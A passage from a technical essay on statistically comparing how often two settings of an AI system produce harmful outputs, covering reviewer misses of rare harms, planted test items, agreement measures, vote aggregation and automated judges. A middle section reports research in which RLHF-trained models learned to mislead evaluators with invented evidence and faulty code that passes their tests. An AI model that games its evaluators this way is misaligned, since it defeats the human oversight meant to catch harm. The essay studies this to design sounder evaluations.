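These targets were still more common than the harms under settings A and B. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) studied rarer targets using data from a phone game in which players search X-ray images of luggage for banned items. Thirty of the 78 kinds of item each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players found only 27% of these, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1%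 of the time. At a sensitivity of 27%, comparing A with B would take about 174,000 judgments per setting, even without false alarms.

The game's players were not professionals, and some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise. But the result suggests that the frequency of each kind of target matters, as well as the overall frequency. If setting A's harm rate of 1 in 1,000 covers ten kinds of harm, each kind appears on average once in 10,000 outputs.

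Most of this research involves images, but Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, found the effect in a task closer to reviewing text. Participants each handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of them were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. This is modest evidence about harms as rare as those under A and B, because each person at that rate received only three attacks.

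Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that people often notice the target but have already pressed the wrong button out of habit, and found that many misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report that later studies found that allowing corrections did not help in harder searches. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to lapses of attention.

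Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity mostly makes people demand more evidence before they report a target. It has no consistent effect on how well they can tell targets from other items. The average shift in the evidence demanded was large, but shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, so the average may be exaggerated. Few of the studies used target rates below 1%.

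Reviewers who are more reluctant to flag harms miss more of them but usually raise fewer false alarms, which can reduce the number of judgments needed to compare A and B. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 70% while the false-alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, the comparison would need about 714,000 judgments per setting instead of 1.05 million. But if the developer rechecks every flag, false alarms matter little and the extra misses increase the number needed.

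Feedback may also determine which way reviewers shift. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger low-prevalence effect when people learned after each answer whether they were right. Earlier experiments found the opposite shift when people sorted items into categories without such feedback. As one category became rare, people started to include milder cases in it. Deciding whether a piece of advice is harmful resembles sorting more than searching, and reviewers rarely learn at once whether they were right. They may therefore begin to flag borderline outputs when real harms are scarce, which would increase false alarms, the kind of error that adds more to the number of checks needed.

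If reviewers read all of A's outputs one week and all of B's the next, they would see twice as many harms in the first week, and their standards might change between the two. The developer can prevent this by mixing the outputs in random order and hiding which setting each came from. Adding reviewers may not solve the problem, because people who see equally few harms can develop the same bias, as *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out.

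### Planting known harms

Many countries require airports to test screeners by inserting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A developer can test reviewers the same way, by planting outputs already known to be harmful among the ones they read. The share of planted outputs that reviewers catch is a direct measure of their sensitivity. About 250 planted harms are enough to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points. This adds very little to the 118,000 judgments in a comparison that allows for reviewers missing 20% of harmful outputs.

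Planting can also make reviewers more sensitive, though this takes more items. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked people to search for a letter T among similar shapes. The ordinary block had 250 trials, 10% of which contained a target. In another block, the researchers added 50 trials that always contained a target and showed people where it was after they answered. People found significantly more of the ordinary targets in this block, without raising more false alarms.

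The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, people searched for both T and O. When the researchers planted only one of the letters, people got no better at finding the other. In a version with eye tracking, 80% of the planted targets were one letter and 20% the other, and people found 75.6% of the ordinary targets overall, compared with 68.0% without planting. They tended to look first at shapes resembling the letter planted more often. A developer who plants only dangerous medical advice may therefore get reviewers who are better at spotting medical harms but no better at spotting financial ones. If the planted harms are more obvious than the real ones, measured sensitivity will also be too high, and reviewers will appear more reliable than they are.

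Planting may also raise the number of false alarms. Chen and Howe tested it as a replacement for having two people read every scan. One person read each image, and the time saved went on planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the experiment with more realistic images, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell images with a target from those without one, and they advised against a clinical trial.

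When harms are rare, planting harmful items could increase the number of judgments needed. Suppose planting raises sensitivity from 70% to 80% but also raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.5%. Comparing A and B would then take about 1.56 million judgments per setting instead of 1.37 million. If every flag were rechecked perfectly, the same change would reduce the number from about 67,000 to 59,000. Planting and rechecking therefore work best together. To make 5% of what reviewers see harmful, the developer would have to plant about 6,100 items among 118,000 outputs, which adds about 5% to the work.

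### When the looser setting is more convincing

All these calculations assume that reviewers make the same mistakes on both settings. Extra judgments can compensate for random errors, but if reviewers miss more of A's harms than B's, the estimated difference between the settings will be biased, and a larger sample will make it more precise without correcting the bias.

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of B's harmful outputs but only 40% of A's, and raise no false alarms. They would then flag 400 outputs per million from each setting, and no sample, however large, would show that A causes twice as much harm. Small differences in false alarm rates can also hide this gap. If reviewers catch 80% of harmful outputs in both settings but wrongly flag 1.00% of B's harmless outputs and 0.96% of A's, perhaps because A's outputs are more fluent, the two overall flag rates are almost identical.

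We have good reason to expect such differences, because a system that optimises for people's approval can earn it by giving better answers or by making bad ones look good. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training makes bad answers look good. They trained two small open models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. Evaluators then judged the models' answers from before and after training on 250 randomly chosen questions per task, without knowing which version had produced each answer.

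The 35 evaluators for the reading task had three minutes per answer, and the ten students who judged programs had ten. Wen and colleagues could check the answers to both tasks independently, because people without time limits had settled the correct answers to the reading questions, and a full set of tests determined whether each program was correct. For the reading task, the researchers trained separate versions of the model with two different reward models, one that predicted people's judgments on that task and one that predicted their general preferences between chatbots. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people check code.

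After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but the share of correct answers barely rose. Evaluators also accepted many more of the wrong answers. The last column of the table shows what would happen if misses changed by the same amount between setting A and setting B and there were no false alarms.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | How many times as harmful as B setting A would appear (true answer: 2) |
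|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 1.18 |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 1.12 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 1.48 |

In all three cases A would still look worse than B, but by much less than it should. If the true gap were smaller, the ranking could reverse. With the miss rates in the first row and true harm rates of 600 per million for the looser setting and 400 for the tighter one, reviewers would flag about 209 and 236 outputs per million, respectively. A large enough study would then wrongly find, with high statistical significance, that the looser setting was safer.

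The evaluators had not become careless, since they still used the full three minutes on the reading task after the models were trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the wrong answers misled people far less often. They warn that developers who spot-check a few examples could be misled in the same way.

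How well these numbers apply to conservatism settings is uncertain. Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training, which is probably a bigger change than going from B to A. Their models had about seven billion parameters and were far weaker than those of 2026. Their evaluators judged difficult questions under time pressure, and wrong answers were common. A stronger model might be better at misleading people, but specialists with more time might be harder to mislead.

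A developer can test for this bias by planting harmful outputs from both settings and measuring reviewers' sensitivity to each. About 290 planted harms per setting are enough to detect a difference between 80% and 70% sensitivity with the usual 80% power. Suitable harms are hard to find, because planting only those that ordinary reviewers have already caught would leave out the convincing ones the test is meant to cover. Wen and colleagues could identify convincing wrong answers because they could check the answers to their tasks. For medical or financial advice, the developer would need specialists with plenty of time, or evidence of what happened to people who followed the advice.

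## What should be done when reviewers disagree?

Reviewers disagree partly because they make mistakes. One reviewer skims a long answer and misses a wrong dose that another catches. Using more reviewers averages out these mistakes. But reviewers also have different views of what counts as harm. One thinks an answer explaining how to fast for five days is dangerous, while another thinks it treats the user as an adult, and neither would change their verdict on a second reading. Adding reviewers would show how common each view is, but not which one the developer should use. So a developer comparing A and B needs both a review procedure that handles mistakes and a decision about what counts as harm.

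### How often reviewers disagree

Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on a subset of their comparisons of Reddit summaries. Hired labellers agreed with the researchers about which of two summaries was better 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

Most of this disagreement seems to come from slips. On comparisons that several labellers judged, taking the most common of three answers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If everyone independently picked the better summary 83% of the time, two people would agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three would agree with a fourth person 78% of the time, very close to the observed 77%. When researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, though some of the increase may come from people giving way to others.

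Random slips do not explain all disagreement about harm. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast. The majority verdict of the remaining 104 should contain very few slips, yet it differed from the verdict of trust and safety experts on 34% of the conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. Random slips would not produce such a lopsided gap. The experts may have applied a stricter standard, or they may have noticed dangers that most people overlook. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that sincere disagreement is hard to separate from error.

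In more recent safety datasets, two reviewers typically agree about 85% of the time. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people chose whether a system should allow, warn, review or refuse, and they agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 labels. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic models, the figure was 85.8% for 1,440 responses. These sets contain far more harm than ordinary traffic. More than a third of the agreed labels in *Guarding with Judgment* were stricter than "allow".

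*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that people who rated harm on a scale usually differed by only one step. It interpreted this as real ambiguity in the outputs rather than random error, though small slips would also produce one-step differences. A more direct test is to give reviewers some disputed outputs again a few weeks later. Reviewers who reverse their verdicts probably made a slip, while those who repeat them probably hold different views.

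### Why agreement figures mislead when harm is rare

Raw agreement is high whenever nearly everything is harmless, because reviewers agree on all the outputs that nobody flags. Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of agreement, tries to correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two reviewers would agree if each kept the same flag rate but flagged outputs at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.6 are high and values below 0.4 are poor.

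The table shows what happens when two reviewers judge a test set in which half the items are harmful, and then a random sample from setting A. Each reviewer has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and their mistakes are independent.

| | Half the outputs harmful | Setting A (1 in 1,000 harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 83% | 98.0% |
| Chance agreement | 52% | 97.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.65 | 0.06 |
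| Gwet's AC1 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Share of one reviewer's flags that the other also flags | 79% | 7% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in both columns. Their kappa falls sharply on A because false alarms far outnumber real harms, and the two reviewers rarely raise the same false alarm. In a milder case from *SalamahBench*, reviewers agreed on the variety of Arabic in 98.1% of responses, but kappa was only 0.42 because one variety dominated.

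Kappa is also unstable when flags are few. In 1,000 outputs from A, each reviewer would raise about 11 flags, and they would share fewer than one on average. If each raises ten, kappa is −0.01 with no shared flags, 0.09 with one and 0.19 with two. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three raters classify 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or communities. Nearly all randomised individuals, and the raters agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was 0.04, with a 95% range from −1 to 1.

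Zec and colleagues recommend replacing kappa with Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently and stays high when one label dominates. For rare harms, this hides disagreement over flags. AC1 is 0.98 for setting A, although a second reviewer would reject 93% of the first reviewer's flags. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also warns against applying kappa's verbal scale to AC1. It is more informative to report how many outputs were flagged by both reviewers, by only one and by neither, along with the reviewers' sensitivity on planted harms.

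### Majority vote or a second check

A developer can reduce slips by having three people judge every output and taking the majority verdict. With the same independent reviewers, the majority catches 89.6% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags about 1 harmless output in 3,400. Comparing A with B then takes about 76,000 outputs and 228,000 judgments per setting, down from 1.05 million judgments when one person reviews each output and nobody checks the flags.

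Having a second reviewer recheck only the flagged outputs takes far fewer judgments, even if that reviewer is no more accurate than the first. If an output counts as harmful only when both reviewers flag it, the comparison takes about 89,000 outputs but only 90,000 judgments per setting. The last column of the table shows the effect when both reviewers make some of the same mistakes.

| Procedure | Harms caught | Outputs per setting | Judgments per setting | Judgments if 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs looks harmful to everyone |
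|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, no check | 80% | 1,054,000 | 1,054,000 | 1,054,000 |
| Majority of three on every output | 90% | 76,000 | 228,000 | 449,000 |
| Two reviewers on every output, a third if they disagree | 90% | 76,000 | 153,000 | 302,000 |
| One reviewer, a second confirms each flag | 64% | 89,000 | 90,000 | 242,000 |
| As above, but a third reviewer decides when the second rejects a flag | 77% | 82,000 | 84,000 | 189,000 |

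Rechecking only the flagged outputs takes less work because the first reviewer passes about 99% of outputs. Only about 1 in 5,000 of the outputs from A that one reviewer has passed is harmful, compared with 1 in 1,000 new outputs from A. A developer can therefore expect to find more harmful outputs by reviewing new ones than by having someone reread the same number of passed ones.

The drawback is lower sensitivity. In 89,000 outputs from A, 89 are harmful on average. The first reviewer flags 71 of them, and the second confirms 57. A slightly larger sample makes up for this in a comparison. But an estimate of A's harm rate based on confirmed flags would be about a quarter too low, even though those flags include about nine false alarms that both reviewers raise. Certifying a limit of 1 in 1,000 also requires a larger clean sample, about 4,680 outputs instead of 3,740.

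Both procedures work badly when the harm is hard to see. In the luggage game, players found 27% of the rarest items. If reviewers did no better, a majority of three would catch only 18% of harms, because the two who missed a harm would usually outvote the one who saw it. Requiring a second reviewer to confirm each flag would catch only 7%. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) likewise warns that majority voting can be accurate overall while missing the rare cases that matter most. If planted harms show that reviewers catch less than about 50% of them, the person checking flags should have more time than the first reviewer and see why the first reviewer objected.

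Extra reviewers also help less when they share mistakes. For example, a correct answer about chemotherapy doses may look alarming to everyone without medical training. Suppose 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs looks harmful to every reviewer, while each reviewer's total false-alarm rate stays at 1%. Compared with independent mistakes, this roughly doubles the judgments needed for a majority of three and multiplies them by 2.7 when a second reviewer confirms flags. If reviewers always made the same mistakes, a second opinion would add nothing. Shared misses are harder to notice than shared false alarms because they look like agreement. If a persuasive answer fools every reviewer, as some answers might in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, no voting rule can catch the mistake.

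### More outputs or more reviewers per output?

Even when rechecking has removed all the false alarms, reading new outputs is better than reading the same ones twice. If each reviewer catches a share s of the harms, two independent readings of the same outputs catch s(2 − s), which is always less than twice the share caught by one reading. At 80% sensitivity, comparing A with B takes about 59,000 judgments per setting if one person reads each output, and about 98,000 if two people do and either can flag it. The exception is when outputs are scarce or expensive to produce.

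Research on ordinary benchmarks reaches a similar conclusion for some purposes. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used five sets of human ratings to simulate comparisons between two models, varying how many people rated each item while keeping the total number of ratings fixed. When the score was how often a model matched the majority verdict, one or two ratings per item usually worked best. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings, the better model won 86% of the time with one rating for each of 2,500 items, but only 56% with 25 ratings for each of 100 items. When the aim was to match the whole spread of opinion, more than ten ratings per item usually worked best.

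*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that the usual one to five raters are often too few, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the developer divides them well. This does not carry over to rare harms. The main simulations compared models that differed greatly, with noise making up 30% of the worse model's behaviour, and even the rarest label made up about 0.8% of the ratings, eight times setting A's harm rate. If ten people each rated the same 100 outputs from setting A, the sample would contain an average of 0.1 harmful outputs, so the 1,000 ratings would provide almost no information about A's harm rate.

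The number of different reviewers also matters. Ratings from the same person are not independent, because a strict reviewer is strict on everything. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested this in a simulation based on social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. When the simulation accounted for the same people rating a whole batch, detecting a difference between two models took two to five times as many ratings, depending on the measure.

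For A and B, the simplest protection is to have every reviewer judge as many outputs from A as from B. Strict reviewers then add about as many extra flags to one setting as to the other. It also helps to have all reviewers judge a small shared set. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons, but they drew 10–20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool. When harm is rare, a shared pool of random outputs would contain almost no harmful ones, so the developer should build the pool mainly from flagged and planted outputs.

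### Estimating each reviewer's accuracy

A majority vote counts every reviewer equally, although some are more reliable than others. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate reliability without knowing the correct answers, which they developed for records of patients' responses. Their model assumes that each output has a true label that nobody observes, and that each reviewer has a fixed sensitivity and specificity. It then alternates between two steps:

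1. Starting from the majority verdicts, estimate how often each reviewer flags outputs that seem harmful and outputs that seem harmless.
2. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each output is harmful, and return to the first step until the numbers stop changing.

The second step multiplies the odds of harm by sensitivity / (1 − specificity) for each flag and by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity for each pass. For the reviewers in the running example, these factors are 80 and about 0.2. An output from A starts with odds of 1 to 999. One flag raises the probability of harm to 7%, and two flags raise it to 87%. If a third reviewer passes the output, the probability falls to 56%, so a two-to-one majority for harm is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A flag from a reviewer who raises only 1 false alarm per 1,000 harmless outputs would by itself raise the probability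 to 44%.

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities directly instead of turning each one into a yes or no. For harm rates, an output with a 56% probability of being harmful would count as 0.56 of a harm. This method ranked models more consistently than majority voting on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons on which two raters agreed only 53% of the time. On ConvAbuse, where raters agreed 84% of the time about how abusive conversations were, the choice of method did not change the ranking.

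When harm is rare, the model has little data for estimating how often each reviewer misses it. According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), three reviewers are enough in principle to identify everyone's error rates if they label enough of the same items. But 10,000 shared outputs from A contain only about ten harmful ones. Even if the developer knew which ten they were, the estimate of each reviewer's sensitivity would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. *VGGSounder* (2025), which labels sounds and images in videos, fixes the answers for a trusted subset and uses that subset to set each person's initial error rates. Planted harms could serve the same purpose, as long as the developer leaves them out when estimating the harm rate.

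The model also assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent given the true label. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this a simplified version of reality that has proved very useful. The assumption is doubtful for subtle harms, because an output that fools one reviewer is likely to fool others. The model also treats a reviewer with an unusual view of harm as inaccurate, because it assumes there is one true label, and gives that person's verdicts less weight. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that such methods can obscure genuine minority perspectives.

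### Sending disputes to experts

Developers often send disputed outputs to someone with more knowledge or more time. *Guarding with Judgment* sent 4,964 labels, about 18%, to adjudication. Two reviewers disagreed on 4,032 of these, and on the other 932 they agreed but a model gave a different label. It is sensible to check some cases where reviewers agree, because that is the only way to find mistakes they share. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which studied AI agents that operate phones, let its two reviewers mark cases as ambiguous, and a third expert then settled them.

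Experts are most useful for checking flags. If the second reviewer is a specialist who confirms 95% of real harms and rejects 99.9% of false alarms, comparing A with B takes about 63,000 outputs per setting instead of 89,000, and the specialist reads only about 670 of them. The developer should hide which setting each output came from, as with other reviewers, and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also recommends hiding what result the researchers expect. According to the paper, one careful person is enough for features with a clear answer. For subjective features, it suggests several people and either a majority vote or the Delphi method, in which people judge separately, see a summary of everyone's reasons and then judge again.

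An expert can settle whether a dose is dangerous, but can't settle in the same way whether a crude joke is harmful. Sending the joke to one expert just gives that person's view the final say.

### One standard of harm or several?

When cases are contested, developers can write down a standard before the review and ask reviewers only whether each output breaks it. *SpecEval* (2025) asked three people to judge whether each of 60 responses complied with a particular statement in OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave, regardless of their opinion of the statement. With a fixed standard, many differences of opinion become mistakes that training and rechecking can reduce. A standard also makes certification possible, because no one can check a limit of 1 harmful output in 1,000 until someone has defined harm.

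Aroyo and colleagues object that safety depends on social and cultural context, and that assuming a single correct answer can have disastrous effects in the real world. On this view, the developer should report a separate harm rate for each standard or group of raters. A written standard leaves the disagreement for its writer to resolve. In Aroyo and colleagues' data, following the experts instead of the crowd would have changed the verdict on a third of the conversations.

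The choice of standard can change the result for A and B. Suppose that, besides the harms everyone recognises, each setting produces 2,000 outputs per million that only some people consider harmful. Under the broader standard, the harm rates are 3,000 per million for A and 2,500 for B. The difference is still 500, but detecting it takes about 172,000 judgments per setting instead of 47,000, even with perfect reviewers. The ranking can also reverse. If the contested outputs are crude jokes that users rate poorly, B may produce more of them because it is optimised less strongly for ratings. If B produces 3,000 per million and A produces 2,000, B is more harmful under the broad standard even though it is safer under the narrow one.

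Leaving the definition to each reviewer is worse than either approach. Suppose each setting produces 2,000 contested outputs per million, and reviewers who use the broad standard happen to judge 20% of A's outputs and 45% of B's. Both settings would then appear to cause 1,400 harms per million, which would hide the twofold difference in the harms everyone recognises.

One study can report several rates if the first reviewers flag anything that any of the standards might count as harmful, and a larger panel then judges only the flagged outputs. If the first reviewers flag 2% of outputs and ten people judge each flagged output, the panel adds 20% to the number of judgments. Separate studies for four groups would take four times as many judgments as one study. If none of the first reviewers belong to a particular group, this method misses harms that only that group would recognise. Demographic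 groups are also a rough substitute for standards, because people within a group disagree.

A developer deciding whether to launch still needs one standard, and must choose it before seeing the results. Otherwise the developer could too easily pick the definition under which the preferred setting passes. But if the panel's verdicts would reverse the ranking of A and B, the developer should publish both rankings, because more judgments would not settle which is right.

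## Can an automated judge replace most of the human judgments?

An automated judge is a model that labels outputs as harmful or harmless in place of a person. It can label a million outputs, but it makes mistakes that people have to measure. A good judge combined with 100 human labels can give a much better estimate of the fault rate than the human labels alone when a quarter of a system's outputs are faulty. But when harm is as rare as it is under settings A and B, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs saves almost no human work. A judge saves most of the work only if its false alarms are rarer than the harm and people can measure how much harm it misses.

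In the usual design, the judge labels a large random sample, which gives a precise flag rate. People and the judge both label a small calibration set, which shows how often the judge misses harm and how often it raises false alarms. The developer then uses these error rates to estimate the rate of harm from the flag rate.

### Moving the limit to allow for errors

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this design to certify that a system's failure rate is below a limit. The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects the flag rate, but Feng and colleagues leave the flag rate alone and move the limit instead. A system exactly at the limit would have a flag rate of

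shifted limit = false-alarm rate + (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × limit

Their main comparison uses a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Suppose people find 20 harmful outputs among the 100, and the judge flags 18 of those 20 and 4 of the 80 harmless ones. The judge's estimated sensitivity is 90% and its estimated false-alarm rate is 5%, so the shifted limit is 26.25%.

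The developer can't simply certify every system with a flag rate below 26.25%, because all three estimates could be wrong by chance. The second step therefore subtracts a safety margin of 1.645 standard errors, which corresponds to a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a system at the limit. The squared standard error is

L′(1 − L′)/N + L² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/m₀

where L is the limit, L′ is the shifted limit, N is the number of outputs that only the judge labels, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-alarm rate. The calibration set contains m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless outputs. The three terms cover chance variation in the flag rate, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate.

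In the example, the margin is 4.1 percentage points, so the system passes if the judge flags less than 22.1% of the large sample. A flag rate of 22.1% corresponds to an estimated harm rate of about 20%. With the 100 human labels alone, the system would pass only if people found at most 17 harmful outputs. A system with a true harm rate of 15% would pass about 94% of the time with the judge and about 76% of the time without it.

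Almost all of the margin comes from the calibration set. If the judge labelled an unlimited number of outputs, the cutoff would rise only from 22.1% to 22.2%. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the cutoff would rise to 25.5%, and a system with an estimated harm rate of up to 24% would pass. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap and prove that more judge labels cannot close it.

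The chance of certifying a bad system is provably at most 5% plus an error term that shrinks as the large sample and both parts of the calibration set grow. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and a safety dataset, the test kept false certifications under control. It passed more good systems than a test using only human labels when the judge was accurate, but did worse when the judge was poor. A developer who tries several judges should choose among them on separate data to avoid the winner's curse.

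Ruling out implausible error rates can narrow the oracle gap. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict each error rate to a range based on the calibration set and then estimate everything together. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence, but it added some bias. The method helps little when harm is rare. If a calibration set contains no harmful outputs, the default range for the sensitivity is 12.5% to 87.5%, which is too wide to be of much use and would still exclude a judge that catches 90% of harmful outputs.

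### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative does not estimate sensitivity or specificity at all. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) treats the judge's labels as rough predictions of the human ones and uses the calibration set to measure how far off they are on average:

estimated harm rate = judge's flag rate in the large sample − (judge's flag rate − human harm rate, both in the calibration set)

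Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, and flags 1.08% of a million outputs from setting A. People find ten harmful outputs in a random calibration set of 10,000, and the judge flags 108. The judge has therefore overstated the rate by 0.98 percentage points. Subtracting that from 1.08% gives an estimate of 0.10%, which is correct.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human harm rate in the calibration set and adjusts it by a weighted amount:

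estimated harm rate = human harm rate + weight × (judge's flag rate in the large sample − judge's flag rate in the calibration set)

If the calibration set contains a larger share of flagged outputs than the large sample, it probably also contains too many harmful ones, so the adjustment lowers the estimate. Giving the adjustment a weight of zero means ignoring the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that plain PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for any imperfect judge, and that PPI++ with the best weight is, in large samples, as precise as any standard method can be for yes-or-no labels. The paper also tested the methods on people's votes between chatbots, using a tenth of the votes as the calibration set. PPI++ gave ranges 27 to 30 percentage points wide, while Rogan–Gladen's were 76 to 96 points wide. PPI methods also usually beat the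 test that Feng and colleagues propose.

The next table applies the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* to settings A and B. The figures are for a judge that catches 80% of harmful outputs and can label as many outputs as the developer wants, assuming that people make no mistakes. Without a judge, the comparison takes 47,000 human judgments per setting.

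| Harmless outputs that the judge flags | Human judgments per setting, plain PPI | Human judgments per setting, PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 631,000 | 45,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 72,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16,000 | 15,000 |
| None | 9,400 | 9,400 |

When the judge raises false alarms on 1% of harmless outputs, plain PPI is far worse than using no judge, because the false alarms add more noise than the large sample removes. PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight of only about 0.07 on setting A, but it saves just 5% of the work. The savings become large when false alarms are much rarer than harm. The last two rows are rough estimates, because the formulas assume many harmful outputs and samples of that size contain only a few.

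### Building a calibration set on purpose

Both forms of PPI need a calibration set drawn at random from the outputs under test. Finding 50 harmful outputs in a random sample would take about 50,000 human judgments at setting A's harm rate and 100,000 at B's. Developers therefore usually construct harmful examples or collect them from elsewhere, which makes plain PPI's estimates badly wrong. If half the calibration set were harmful, plain PPI would estimate A's harm rate at 10.6% instead of 0.1%.

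Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, favour the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason. It uses harmful and harmless outputs separately, so their shares in the calibration set don't matter. The judge only has to make mistakes at the same rates on the calibration set as on the real outputs. Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval that allows for chance in both samples, and a rule for dividing the human labels between the two kinds of output. When the judge is fairly accurate, the interval is shortest if

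harmful labels / harmless labels = (share flagged / share passed) × √(miss rate / false-alarm rate)

For setting A and a judge with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, this rule gives about one harmful output for every 20 harmless ones. The rule uses the flag rate to approximate the harm rate, which works poorly when most flags are false. Their variance formula gives a ratio of about 1 to 250. The two ratios give nearly the same precision, but an equal split would take about twice as many labels to match it. So most of the labels should go to harmless outputs, even though harmful ones are harder to find.

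Even with the best split, a judge's false-alarm rate is as hard to measure precisely as a human reviewer's. With 1,000 harmless outputs, an estimated rate of 1% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which is three times as large as a limit of 1 in 1,000. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 points would take about 110,000 harmless outputs.

With 1,000 harmless and 50 harmful outputs in the calibration set, the test in *Noisy but Valid* would typically set the cutoff for a limit of 1 in 1,000 at a flag rate of about 0.56%. But this judge flags 1% of harmless outputs, so even a setting that never caused harm would pass less than one time in ten. For setting B to pass 80% of the time, people would have to label about 448,000 harmless outputs, 23 times as many as they would need to label to certify B without a judge.

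Feng and colleagues give a formula for when their test beats human labels alone, assuming a random calibration set. If the true harm rate is half the limit and the judge catches 90% of harm, the judge's false-alarm rate has to be below about 5% when the limit is 25%, but below about 0.02% when the limit is 1 in 1,000. They note that their approximations may be less accurate when failures are rare.

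Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about estimates. A judge that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless outputs has to be right more than about 85% of the time to beat human labels alone when half the outputs are harmful, and more than 99.9% of the time at setting A's harm rate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, was accurate enough to beat human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

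### When false alarms are very rare

A judge with very few false alarms allows a much simpler method. False alarms can only add to the flags, so

harm rate ≤ flag rate / sensitivity

and the developer doesn't need to measure the false-alarm rate at all. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 labels a million outputs from setting B. It flags about 500 of them. If it also flags 40 of 50 outputs known to be harmful, its sensitivity is at least 68% with 95% confidence, and B's harm rate is at most about 0.8 in 1,000. B meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 after people have judged 50 outputs instead of 19,440.

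This saving depends on whether the 50 known harms resemble the real ones. If the judge catches only 40% of real harms, a setting that causes harm in 1 output in 1,000 would also produce about 500 flags in a million outputs. It would pass with the same apparent margin as B, even though it causes twice as much harm. Neither labelling more outputs with the judge nor constructing more examples of the same kind would reveal the problem.

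Mistakes by the people who label the calibration set can also make the judge's measured sensitivity too high, as planted harms do when they are too obvious. If a harmful but persuasive answer fools both the labelers and the judge, the labelers record it as harmless and the judge's pass counts as correct.

### How much harm do judges miss?

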